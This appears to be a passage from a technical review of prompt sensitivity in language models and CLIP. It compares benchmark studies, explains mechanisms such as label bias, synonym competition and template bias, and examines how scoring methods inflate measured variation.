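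GPT-4o scored 78.6% when "@" separated the examples in its prompt and 33.0% when a question mark did. Its average over the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and that the standard deviation would be below six points without it, which is still a lot for a change of one character. This particular problem cannot arise in a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples to separate. Stating in the prompt which separator it uses is a partial remedy, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points.

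Ordinary changes of format have much smaller effects on recent large models. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) mainly compared five methods for making models less sensitive to format, using eight open models and 52 tasks. They also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two leading models of the time, on ten of the tasks, again with solved examples in the prompt. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On single tasks, the two large models still varied by eight to ten points. DeepSeek V3 was much more accurate than GPT-4.1 (74% against 62%) but slightly more sensitive to format, so the more accurate model isn't always the less sensitive one.

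The difference between GPT-4o's spread of 45.6 points and GPT-4.1's 3.2 probably comes more from the experiments than from the models. Su and colleagues measured GPT-4o's spread on one benchmark and included separators that few people would use, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues averaged GPT-4.1's over ten tasks.

### Typing errors and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on newer models prompted without solved examples. The study tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. It altered the prompts in four ways: word-level changes (such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces), padding (quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt), added context (such as personas and emotional phrases) and paraphrases of the question. For each group, the table gives the accuracy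 loss, in points, from the most harmful change, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
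| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that they are much less sensitive. The table largely reconciles the two conclusions, because the difference between the models depends on the kind of change. Padding, the closest thing in the table to a format change, lowers the two commercial models' scores by less than two points and the open models' scores by between 5 and 22. Word-level changes lower every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, so the more capable models are little better at handling them.

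Whether typing errors belong under prompt sensitivity is debatable, because they damage the text that the model has to read, which can make a question harder even if its meaning survives. Romanou and colleagues checked the altered questions with a judge model, adding human experts for the riskiest changes, and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The losses from typing errors matter when assessing how well a classifier copes with real users, but the padding and paraphrase columns are more relevant when comparing two cleanly written templates.

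Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.2. The researchers ran GPT-5 with only minimal reasoning before each answer, so it may do better in normal use. But reasoning helped only slightly in their one test of this idea, on Claude Opus 4.5. When the model reasoned step by step, its average loss across three kinds of word-level change fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

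Among the open models, size does not reliably predict stability. Llama 3.1 70B loses about half as much to padding as the 8B version, but Qwen 3 8B loses more than twice as much as the 4B version. Su and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B increased the spread on a test of common-sense questions from 29 to 40 points. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta found that average sensitivity to format differed by a factor of more than 30 across four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Mehta also measured how often a change of format makes answers unreadable to the scoring program.

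A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts even one swap between neighbouring models, which would leave a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking, so the correlations are more informative. Without solved examples, they were 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, but 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or new lines. Seemingly harmless padding can therefore substantially reorder the open models. The ranking test did not include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

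Evidence from medicine is weaker. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three biomedical models on 100 exam questions, and warns that small changes in wording make such models unsafe. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, but these numbers closely match its figures for the share of responses that were valid, not the share that were correct. Some of the rewordings are also doubtful, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to a patient's body) with "stethoscope". The study gives a reason to test medical systems with several wordings, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose.

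### Stable totals and unstable answers

As with CLIP, a language model's total score can stay about the same even when many individual answers change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) lets us examine both the totals and the individual answers. The LSAT is the American law school admission test, and each question has five answer choices. Ku gave the same 1,037 questions to eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, under three prompts. The first just asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an expert LSAT instructor and prescribed a method. The third told it to reply with only a single letter.

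In two further experiments, Ku shuffled the answer choices and asked each question five times. The table shows the spread across the three prompts, the share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong after shuffling, and the share on which all five answers agreed.

| Model | Accuracy, simple prompt | Spread over three prompts | Changed by shuffling | Same answer five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
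| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 0.2 | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 0.2 | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 0.8 | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 0.2 | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 0.7 | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 0.1 | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 1.3 | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 1.5 | 25.0% | 44.6% |

Total scores barely changed between prompts for any model. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku showed statistically that all differences between prompts were smaller than two points, both overall and on each part of the test. The two small models had spreads of only 1.3 and 1.5 points, but their answers varied too much to show the same thing statistically.

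When the choices were shuffled, the 7B model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 158 right that it had previously got wrong. These changes almost cancelled out, so its total score changed by less than a point. GPT-5 changed on only five questions. Total scores therefore understate how much more stable the large models are than the small ones.

The small models' answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. When given exactly the same question five times, the 7B model repeated its answer every time on only about a third of the questions. Much of the change after shuffling would therefore probably have occurred without it. To isolate the effect of a prompt change on single answers, evaluators have to compare the variation after the change with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

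Ku's results also show that a short test can easily make a model look sensitive to its prompt. On a newer exam with 77 questions, the 8B model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three prompts, a spread of 17 points, compared with 1.5 points on the 1,037 questions. With only 77 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of 5.6 points, so much of the 17-point spread was probably noise.

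The LSAT can show only a limited amount about leading models, because they answer nearly every question correctly and their answers to easy questions rarely change with the prompt. The ten exams in the larger set are also old enough to have been in the training data, and a model might recognise a memorised question under any instruction. Ku considers memorisation unlikely to matter much, because the leading models did about as well on the newer exam, which was published after their training data ended.

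Romanou and colleagues found more instability in single answers on their benchmarks. They mark each answer as right or wrong and divide the variance of these marks into two parts. One part comes from differences between questions, since some are harder than others. The other comes from changes in the result on the same question when the prompt changes:

$$\text{share due to prompts} = \frac{\text{average over questions of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

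Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the proportion of prompts under which the model gets question *i* right, and *p̄* is its average accuracy. The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these figures also include random variation between runs, and so they are upper limits.

Overall accuracy can stay stable even when prompts account for half of the variance in whether individual answers are correct. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other ten right under half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 95%, and prompts account for 53% of the variance. Accuracy will stay close to 95% if different prompts cause errors on different questions, but it will jump between 90% and 100% if the same prompts cause errors on all ten.

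## Why do prompts with the same meaning give different answers?

A zero-shot classifier's training does not force two wordings of the same request to produce the same scores. The answer changes when a new wording raises another label's score above the original's. Researchers have traced these changes to several causes, including unfamiliar wording, a built-in bias toward certain labels, and competition between synonyms. Each explains part of the variation, but none lets an evaluator calculate in advance how much a rewording will reduce accuracy.

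### Why templates help CLIP, and how they can bias it

A bare label such as "cat" is an unusual input for CLIP's text encoder, which learned mostly from longer captions. This mismatch explains why a template usually raises accuracy, but not why it lowered accuracy on textures and satellite images, or why two full sentences can give different results. (Ambiguous class names are a separate problem.)

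Zhang and colleagues look for the cause in the template's own embedding. They compare each image with three texts, using cosine similarity each time:

| Measure | Text that they compare with the image |
|---|---|
| Template-sample similarity | the blank template, "a photo of a {}" |
| Class-sample similarity | the bare class name, "cat" |
| Prompt-sample similarity | the full prompt, "a photo of a cat" |

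Images that lie closer to the blank template also tend to lie closer to the full prompts for every class, whether or not the class is correct. Zhang and colleagues call this template bias. To see whether it affects accuracy, they sorted the satellite images of EuroSAT into groups of 400 by similarity to the blank template, and found a correlation of 0.9 between a group's similarity and its accuracy. But elsewhere in the paper they report a correlation of −0.98 for the original CLIP on EuroSAT and don't explain the change of sign, so the link may be strong but its direction is unclear.

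The explanation is also incomplete, because template bias can change an answer only if it affects some classes more than others. If a template raises an image's similarity to every class prompt by 0.05, the classifier still picks the same class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism is unclear.

Their correction uses empty prompts, such as "a photo of nothing", which contain the template but no category. GPT-4 wrote 100 words and phrases for emptiness, and the researchers kept the 25 whose embeddings were closest to the class names. They then retrained CLIP so that each empty prompt would be equally similar to all images, first with the empty prompts alone and then with a few labelled images as well. With one labelled image per class, the correction raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 72.3% to 78.4% and average accuracy over eleven datasets from 72.5% to 73.6%.

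Moving all images closer to the empty prompts, or further away, lowered accuracy. This supports the idea that uneven similarity causes the errors. But the correction changes the model and relies on labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the template's effect on a zero-shot classifier comes from this bias.

### A preference for certain labels

A prompt can lead a language model to favour one label even before the text to be classified is added. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics without solved examples. Each topic had the same number of entries in the test set, but GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It generally chose labels more often if they were more common words on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. The researchers also found that GPT-3 favoured labels that occur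 often or late among solved examples, but this can't affect zero-shot prompts because they contain no solved examples.

They measure the preference by replacing the input with a content-free one, such as "N/A". With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for this empty input, where an unbiased classifier would give 50%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty one and picks the label with the largest ratio.

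In an invented case, the empty input gives positive 0.8 and negative 0.2, and a review gives 0.7 and 0.3:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Review | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Review divided by empty input | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The raw answer is positive, but the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review, so the calibrated answer is negative. Now suppose a second template has no preference for either label, and the review changes the odds by the same factor. The raw probabilities are then 0.37 for positive and 0.63 for negative, so the raw answer is negative. Calibration removes the disagreement between the two templates because they differ only in their preference for a label.

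Without solved examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on the encyclopaedia entries. Accuracy rose by only 4.2 points on film reviews and did not rise on one test of logical entailment. Zhao and colleagues also tested 15 formats on the film reviews, this time with solved examples. Calibration raised the average and worst accuracy and reduced the variation between formats, so the formats' different biases toward particular labels had caused some of that variation.

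The correction is itself sensitive to the choice of empty input. On news topics, accuracy was 48.5% without calibration, 57.3% when the empty input was "abc", and 65.5% when it was a string of random characters. Some tasks also have no neutral input. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match perfectly, and the model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that does answer the question. Dividing by the probability the model gives that label can then add bias.

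### Competition between synonyms

A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, including many ways of saying the same thing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. Much of the probability goes to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle", even if the model gives a high probability to baths in general. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

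Competition among synonyms can contribute to prompt sensitivity if a new wording changes how the model divides probability among them. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this competition much as Zhao and colleagues correct for label preference. Holtzman's method divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short, uninformative text, such as "? the answer is:". This makes up for the rarity of a phrase like "whirlpool bath".

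On film reviews, the correction raised average accuracy over 15 templates for all eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But accuracy also varied more between templates for seven of the eight. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the average rose from 56.1% to 66.2% and the standard deviation over templates from 9.0 to 15.7 points. Part of the reason may be that the uncorrected model was often close to guessing, which left its accuracy little room to vary.

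Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition was the cause by reversing a set of questions about causes and effects. They compared how likely "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" each made the continuation "the bar closed", instead of comparing the two as continuations of "The bar closed because". Since the model scores the same words both times, synonyms cannot compete. They conclude that competition was the main reason for the lower uncorrected scores, but their figures are less clear. The reversal improved on the uncorrected score for only four of the eight models, and for the largest GPT-3 it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%.

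Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to rule out competition for individual questions. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of the two highest-scoring options, and *M* the total probability of all options. Synonyms cannot have changed the answer if

$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

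Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other texts. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45, still less than for "whirlpool bath".

For models trained to follow instructions, listing the options and adding two solved examples was usually enough to satisfy this condition. Competition could then have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets, so synonyms are unlikely to explain most of these models' errors when the prompt lists the options. But giving the options more probability didn't always raise accuracy. Listing them substantially lowered accuracy for two models trained only to predict the next token.

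### Familiar wording

The mismatch between bare labels and captions has a counterpart in language models, which tend to do better with prompts that resemble their training text. Researchers usually measure this familiarity by perplexity. For a text of *t* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. More predictable texts have lower perplexity.

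*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea without solved examples, using 94 to 178 prompts for each of seven classification tasks. On news topics, OPT 175B, an open model from 2022, scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Every prompt listed the permitted labels, so the lower score was not simply due to vagueness about the choices.

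The table shows the rank correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy. A negative value means that familiar prompts did better. The last two columns compare the three lowest-perplexity prompts with handwritten ones, in accuracy points. Bloom is another open model of similar size.

| Task | Correlation, OPT | Correlation, Bloom | Gain, OPT | Gain, Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | −0.44 | +6.5 | −12.5 |
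| Encyclopaedia topics | −0.42 | −0.21 | −5.7 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −0.55 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | −0.51 | +10.2 | +10.0 |
| Grammaticality | −0.02 | −0.26 | +3.1 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews | +0.20 | −0.14 | +1.4 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −0.03 | −2.3 | +7.8 |

Choosing familiar (low-perplexity) prompts helped by about two points on average, but it could hurt on any one task. On AG News, it lowered Bloom's score by 12.5 points, even though Bloom's familiar prompts generally did better there. Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a prompt suit a particular model. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate.

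Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, used perplexity to choose a template for each input, again without labels. They tested two Chinese models of an older type that fills in a missing word, on eight datasets. The method beat a random choice in 15 of 16 comparisons with handwritten templates, but in only 11 with automatically generated ones. Their perplexity calculation also favoured longer sentences, so a good score can reflect length rather than familiarity.

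Evidence on newer models is indirect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) reports correlations between −0.17 and −0.23 for Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. But these correlations are across different problems, and a problem with unusual wording may simply be harder, so they are weak evidence about whether a more familiar wording of the same problem would help.

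### How small differences spread through a network

Two accounts from 2026 examine what happens inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a prompt at a given layer of the network. The layers above turn this list into a log-probability for the correct answer. Let Δ*h* be the difference between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts. The gradient, *g*, shows how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. For small differences, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with a straight line, gives

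$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot \Delta h = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where the double bars denote length and *θ* is the angle between the two lists, seen as directions. Since a cosine is never greater than 1, the change in log-probability cannot exceed ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖, as long as the approximation holds.

If a model drew equivalent prompts together, ‖Δ*h*‖ would shrink and the outputs would have to agree. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison drew images of the same class together through most of its layers. Language models instead moved equivalent prompts apart, and in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between them grew from almost 0 to about 70. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the upper limit rose. Liu and Chu found the same trend in all eleven models they tested, the largest with four billion parameters.

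The actual change can be much smaller than the upper limit. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the limit is 7, but with a cosine of 0.02 the log-probability changes by only 0.14. In Liu and Chu's results, digits, which were not among the answer options, had a higher limit than the options but changed less. A straight-line approximation may also be poor over long distances.

They tested the role of the distance more directly by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer. On school science questions, Qwen1.5-4B's log-probability for the correct answer differed between the two prompts by 2.49 on average, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. Some reduction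 was inevitable, because copying the hidden state makes the remaining computations more alike.

Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This agrees with Romanou and colleagues' finding that word-level errors reduced every model's accuracy more than paraphrases did.

### Interactions between words

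Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ask how a template changes the way a model combines the words of a question. They replace some words with a placeholder and record the score *v*, the log-odds of the correct answer. For two words, the interaction is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its members:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

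The idiom "green hand" means a beginner. In an invented example, the model's score is 0 with neither word, 0.1 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 1.5 with both. The interaction between the two words is 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.2. The same method works for larger groups of words, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's score. Any function of the words can be broken down this way, so the exact fit doesn't prove that the model works like this. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the scores, which is more informative.

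One example asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed a model's answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. For an interaction of strength *a* under one template and *b* under another, Qin and colleagues compute

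$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

and average the result over the strong interactions, the questions and the pairs of templates. The two interactions in the example give about 0.03 and 2. Two is the maximum, which any change of sign produces.

The averages for 50 open models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept roughly the same strength. But even when the answer stayed the same, most interactions reversed or changed by more than a factor of two, so a high value doesn't mean that a particular answer will change. Still, models with higher values tended to give less consistent answers.

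Qin and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in larger models within a family, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included solved examples. The first example usually reduced sensitivity the most, which suggests that zero-shot prompts are especially sensitive. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input, were more sensitive than models that use all of them. All four factors mainly affected interactions between few words, which were already the most stable. However, in Romanou and colleagues' tests, larger models sometimes lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones.

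### What an evaluator can predict in advance

Some of these mechanisms yield a forecast before anyone has labelled a test set, while others mainly describe a difference after it has appeared.

| Mechanism | What the evaluator needs | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with captions | the class names | a sentence will usually beat a bare name |
| Template bias | unlabelled images | no reliable direction so far |
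| Label preference | an empty input | which label the template favours |
| Competition between synonyms | label probabilities for unlabelled inputs | which answers competition cannot have changed |
| Perplexity | unlabelled inputs | which prompts are more likely to do well |
| Taylor expansion | hidden states and gradients | an approximate limit on the change in log-probability |
| Interactions | correct answers and many runs with masked words | nothing about a new prompt; it describes changes afterwards |

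The Taylor expansion is little use for prediction, because anyone who has the hidden states for both prompts can also compute both answers. Comparing the answers gives a simpler limit on the difference in accuracy, without needing labels. If two prompts give different answers on 120 of 1,000 inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most 12 percentage points. Finding out which prompt is more accurate, and by how much, still requires labels.

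## How much of the variation comes from vague prompts and crude scoring?

Vague prompts and crude scoring explain most of the variation in small language models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests. When tested, clearer prompts and better scoring each removed between three quarters and nearly all of it. On text classification, clearer prompts helped much less reliably, and many individual answers still changed with the prompt even under good scoring. Crude scoring explains none of the variation in contrastive models such as CLIP, because they produce no written answer that could be misread.

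### Replacing label probabilities with a judge model

Hua and colleagues make the fullest case that researchers have overstated prompt sensitivity. They argue that models often give the same answer in different words, and that rigid scoring programs count these as different answers. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones, all from 2024 or early 2025, on six benchmarks with twelve templates each.

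One study scored multiple-choice questions in two ways. The first method compared the probabilities each model gave the options. The second let the model write a reply, which a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

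The wording of the templates may explain this. In one, the instruction is to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will start with "I", so the options' first-token probabilities are a poor guide to which one it will choose.

Hua and colleagues report that Gemma-2's accuracy with the judge still varied over a range of 17 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures cannot both be right, because twelve scores with a range *R* have a standard deviation of at least *R*/√24, which is 3.5 points here. A range of 1.7 points would fit the reported standard deviation, so the decimal point in the range is probably misplaced.

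Better scoring also made model rankings more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four models under both methods. The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect correlation of 1 that the judge closed.

| Benchmark | Task | Traditional scoring | Judge | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 0.30 | 0.92 | 88% |
| NarrativeQA | questions about stories | 0.59 | 0.87 | 67% |
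| OpenbookQA | elementary science | 0.42 | 0.74 | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.15 | 0.50 | 41% |

Rankings on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of these tests, remained unstable even with the judge. Hua and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models. Adding clearly stronger models raises a rank correlation even if the weaker ones keep changing places.

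In the multiple-choice experiments, the model writes its answer freely and a judge model interprets it more leniently. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, help to separate the effects of these two changes. The traditional program for MATH also read written answers, but it simplified mathematical expressions and recognised equivalent ones. Its average rank correlation over all seven models was 0.96, the same as the judge's. A careful program can therefore do as well as a judge model when answers have a form that it can check. The cruder program for NarrativeQA counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the correct answer was "50 years".

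Three students checked the judge's verdicts by marking one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.92 overall between the students' majority verdict and the judge. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but at least 0.98 on all three multiple-choice tests, where the judge only has to identify which option a reply names. The high agreement on multiple-choice tests is good evidence that label-probability scoring, rather than unstable answers, caused nearly all of Gemma-2's variation on ARC-Challenge.

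### Errors in reading written answers

Programs that search a written reply for a label make their own mistakes. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a search with text patterns failed to find any answer in less than 1% of ARC-Challenge replies for most of the models, but in 97.6% for the smallest EuroLLM model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it failed on 8% of ARC-Challenge replies and 47% of replies on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A strict program can therefore favour one model over another even when both receive the same prompt.

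Leading models also lose points this way. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the solution by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Lightly cleaning up the replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose replies were already in the right format gained nothing.

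In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, one model scored 0.3% when scoring required an exact match and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with the correct answer.

A scoring program's errors in reading replies create prompt sensitivity only if their frequency changes with the prompt. A program that misses a fifth of the correct answers under every template lowers the score but adds no spread between templates. The frequency probably did change in one of the cybersecurity audit's tests, where the program read only the last line of each reply and different ways of prompting moved scores by up to 40 points. The audit classifies this as prompt sensitivity because each prompt produced new replies, but a program that read the whole reply might have found a much smaller difference.

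### Prompts that state the task and the labels

Pecher and colleagues attribute the variation to underspecified prompts, which omit the task and the permitted labels. Many studies of prompt sensitivity use such prompts. A typical one for film reviews is the review followed by "All in all, the film was". A model can reasonably continue with "superb" or "too long", neither of which is a label. A clear prompt includes instructions to determine the sentiment and to answer only "negative" or "positive".

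Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten clear ones on three text-classification datasets and four multiple-choice ones. They used five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, testing a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and a version trained to follow instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, clear prompts cut the variation in accuracy from 20–30% to 2–3%, though average accuracy rose by only about 3%. They call this variation "spread", but their charts show standard deviations, so these figures may not be the difference between the best and worst prompts.

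The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of clarity, because the clear prompts are also more alike, which may explain some of the drop in variation. All ten clear prompts for multiple choice ask for a single letter and end with "Answer:". The minimal prompts end in several ways, such as "It is", "Everything points to" or the question itself. A fairer test would vary the endings of the clear prompts as much as those of the minimal ones.

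On text classification, the results were mixed. Clear prompts gave lower accuracy than minimal ones on AG News for every model. With two of the Llama models, they also did worse on film reviews and emotions, sometimes with more variation between prompts. Most of these failures involved base models, which may handle long instructions badly, but the drop on AG News also appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues suspect something particular to that dataset, such as leaked test data. Gonen and colleagues had already found a 30-point gap on AG News between two prompts that both listed the labels, so naming the labels is not enough to make accuracy stable.

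### What vague prompts do inside the model

With minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 8B assigned the labels probabilities from about 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−31</sup>. Pecher and colleagues argue that choosing the larger of two such small probabilities is close to choosing at random. Clear prompts usually produced much higher probabilities. Prompts with higher average label probabilities also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34 for three Llama models.

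But a tiny probability can still be informative. If "positive" gets 10<sup>−8</sup> and "negative" gets 10<sup>−10</sup>, "positive" is 100 times as likely. Llama 3.2 3B classified film reviews well even though its label probabilities were small. Low values suggest that the prompt doesn't lead naturally to a label, but they don't prove that the answers are arbitrary.

Pecher and colleagues also tested whether the network contained the information needed for the right answer even when its output was wrong. For each layer, they trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from the numbers that layer produced for a prompt. On film reviews and AG News, from the middle layers onward, the probes were almost as accurate with minimal prompts as with clear ones. On multiple-choice questions, the probes were about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts.

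This suggests that on the simpler text tasks, vague prompts leave the information in place but make it hard to read from the output. On multiple-choice questions, they also seem to damage the model's processing, which better scoring alone can't fully repair. Because the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples, the results show what information was present, but not whether the model would have used it.

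For both kinds of prompt, adding two solved examples per class reduced the variation more consistently than any other remedy in the study. Calibration, which corrects a model's built-in preference for certain labels, helped slightly less, and combining the two added little. Pecher and colleagues infer that the two remedies fix the same problem. Solved examples show the model which labels to use and where to put them, but a classifier that receives them is no longer zero-shot.

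### How much each explanation accounts for

The table shows how much each remedy reduced the variation across prompts. The first three rows give standard deviations in accuracy points from Hua and colleagues, who included two older models to check that the effect was not limited to recent ones. The last row comes from Pecher and colleagues.

| Remedy | Model or task | Before | After | Reduction |
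|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Gemma-2 9B, ARC-Challenge | 28 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Judge model | Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 1.8 | 87% |
| Judge model | Mistral 7B | 3.9 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Clear prompts | multiple choice | 20–30 | 2–3 | about 90% |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates all list the options and ask for a choice, yet label-probability scoring still gave Gemma-2 a standard deviation of 28 points. Pecher and colleagues used the same kind of scoring with their clear prompts and found little variation, probably because their prompts ask for one letter immediately after "Answer:", while several of Hua and colleagues' templates ask for a whole sentence. Label-probability scoring works if the prompt leads the model to put the label where the program looks for it, and even a clear prompt can fail to do this.

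Vague prompts and crude scoring don't explain all of the variation. Romanou and colleagues told their models to output the letter of the answer, so the prompts specified the form of the reply. Typing errors and other word-level changes still lowered every model's score by at least six points. Changes that leave the words intact often matter less. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a statistical test in which choices such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect on performance. The case for blaming the evaluation is therefore strongest for variation across templates and formats, and weak for variation caused by damaged text.

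### Answers that still change under good scoring

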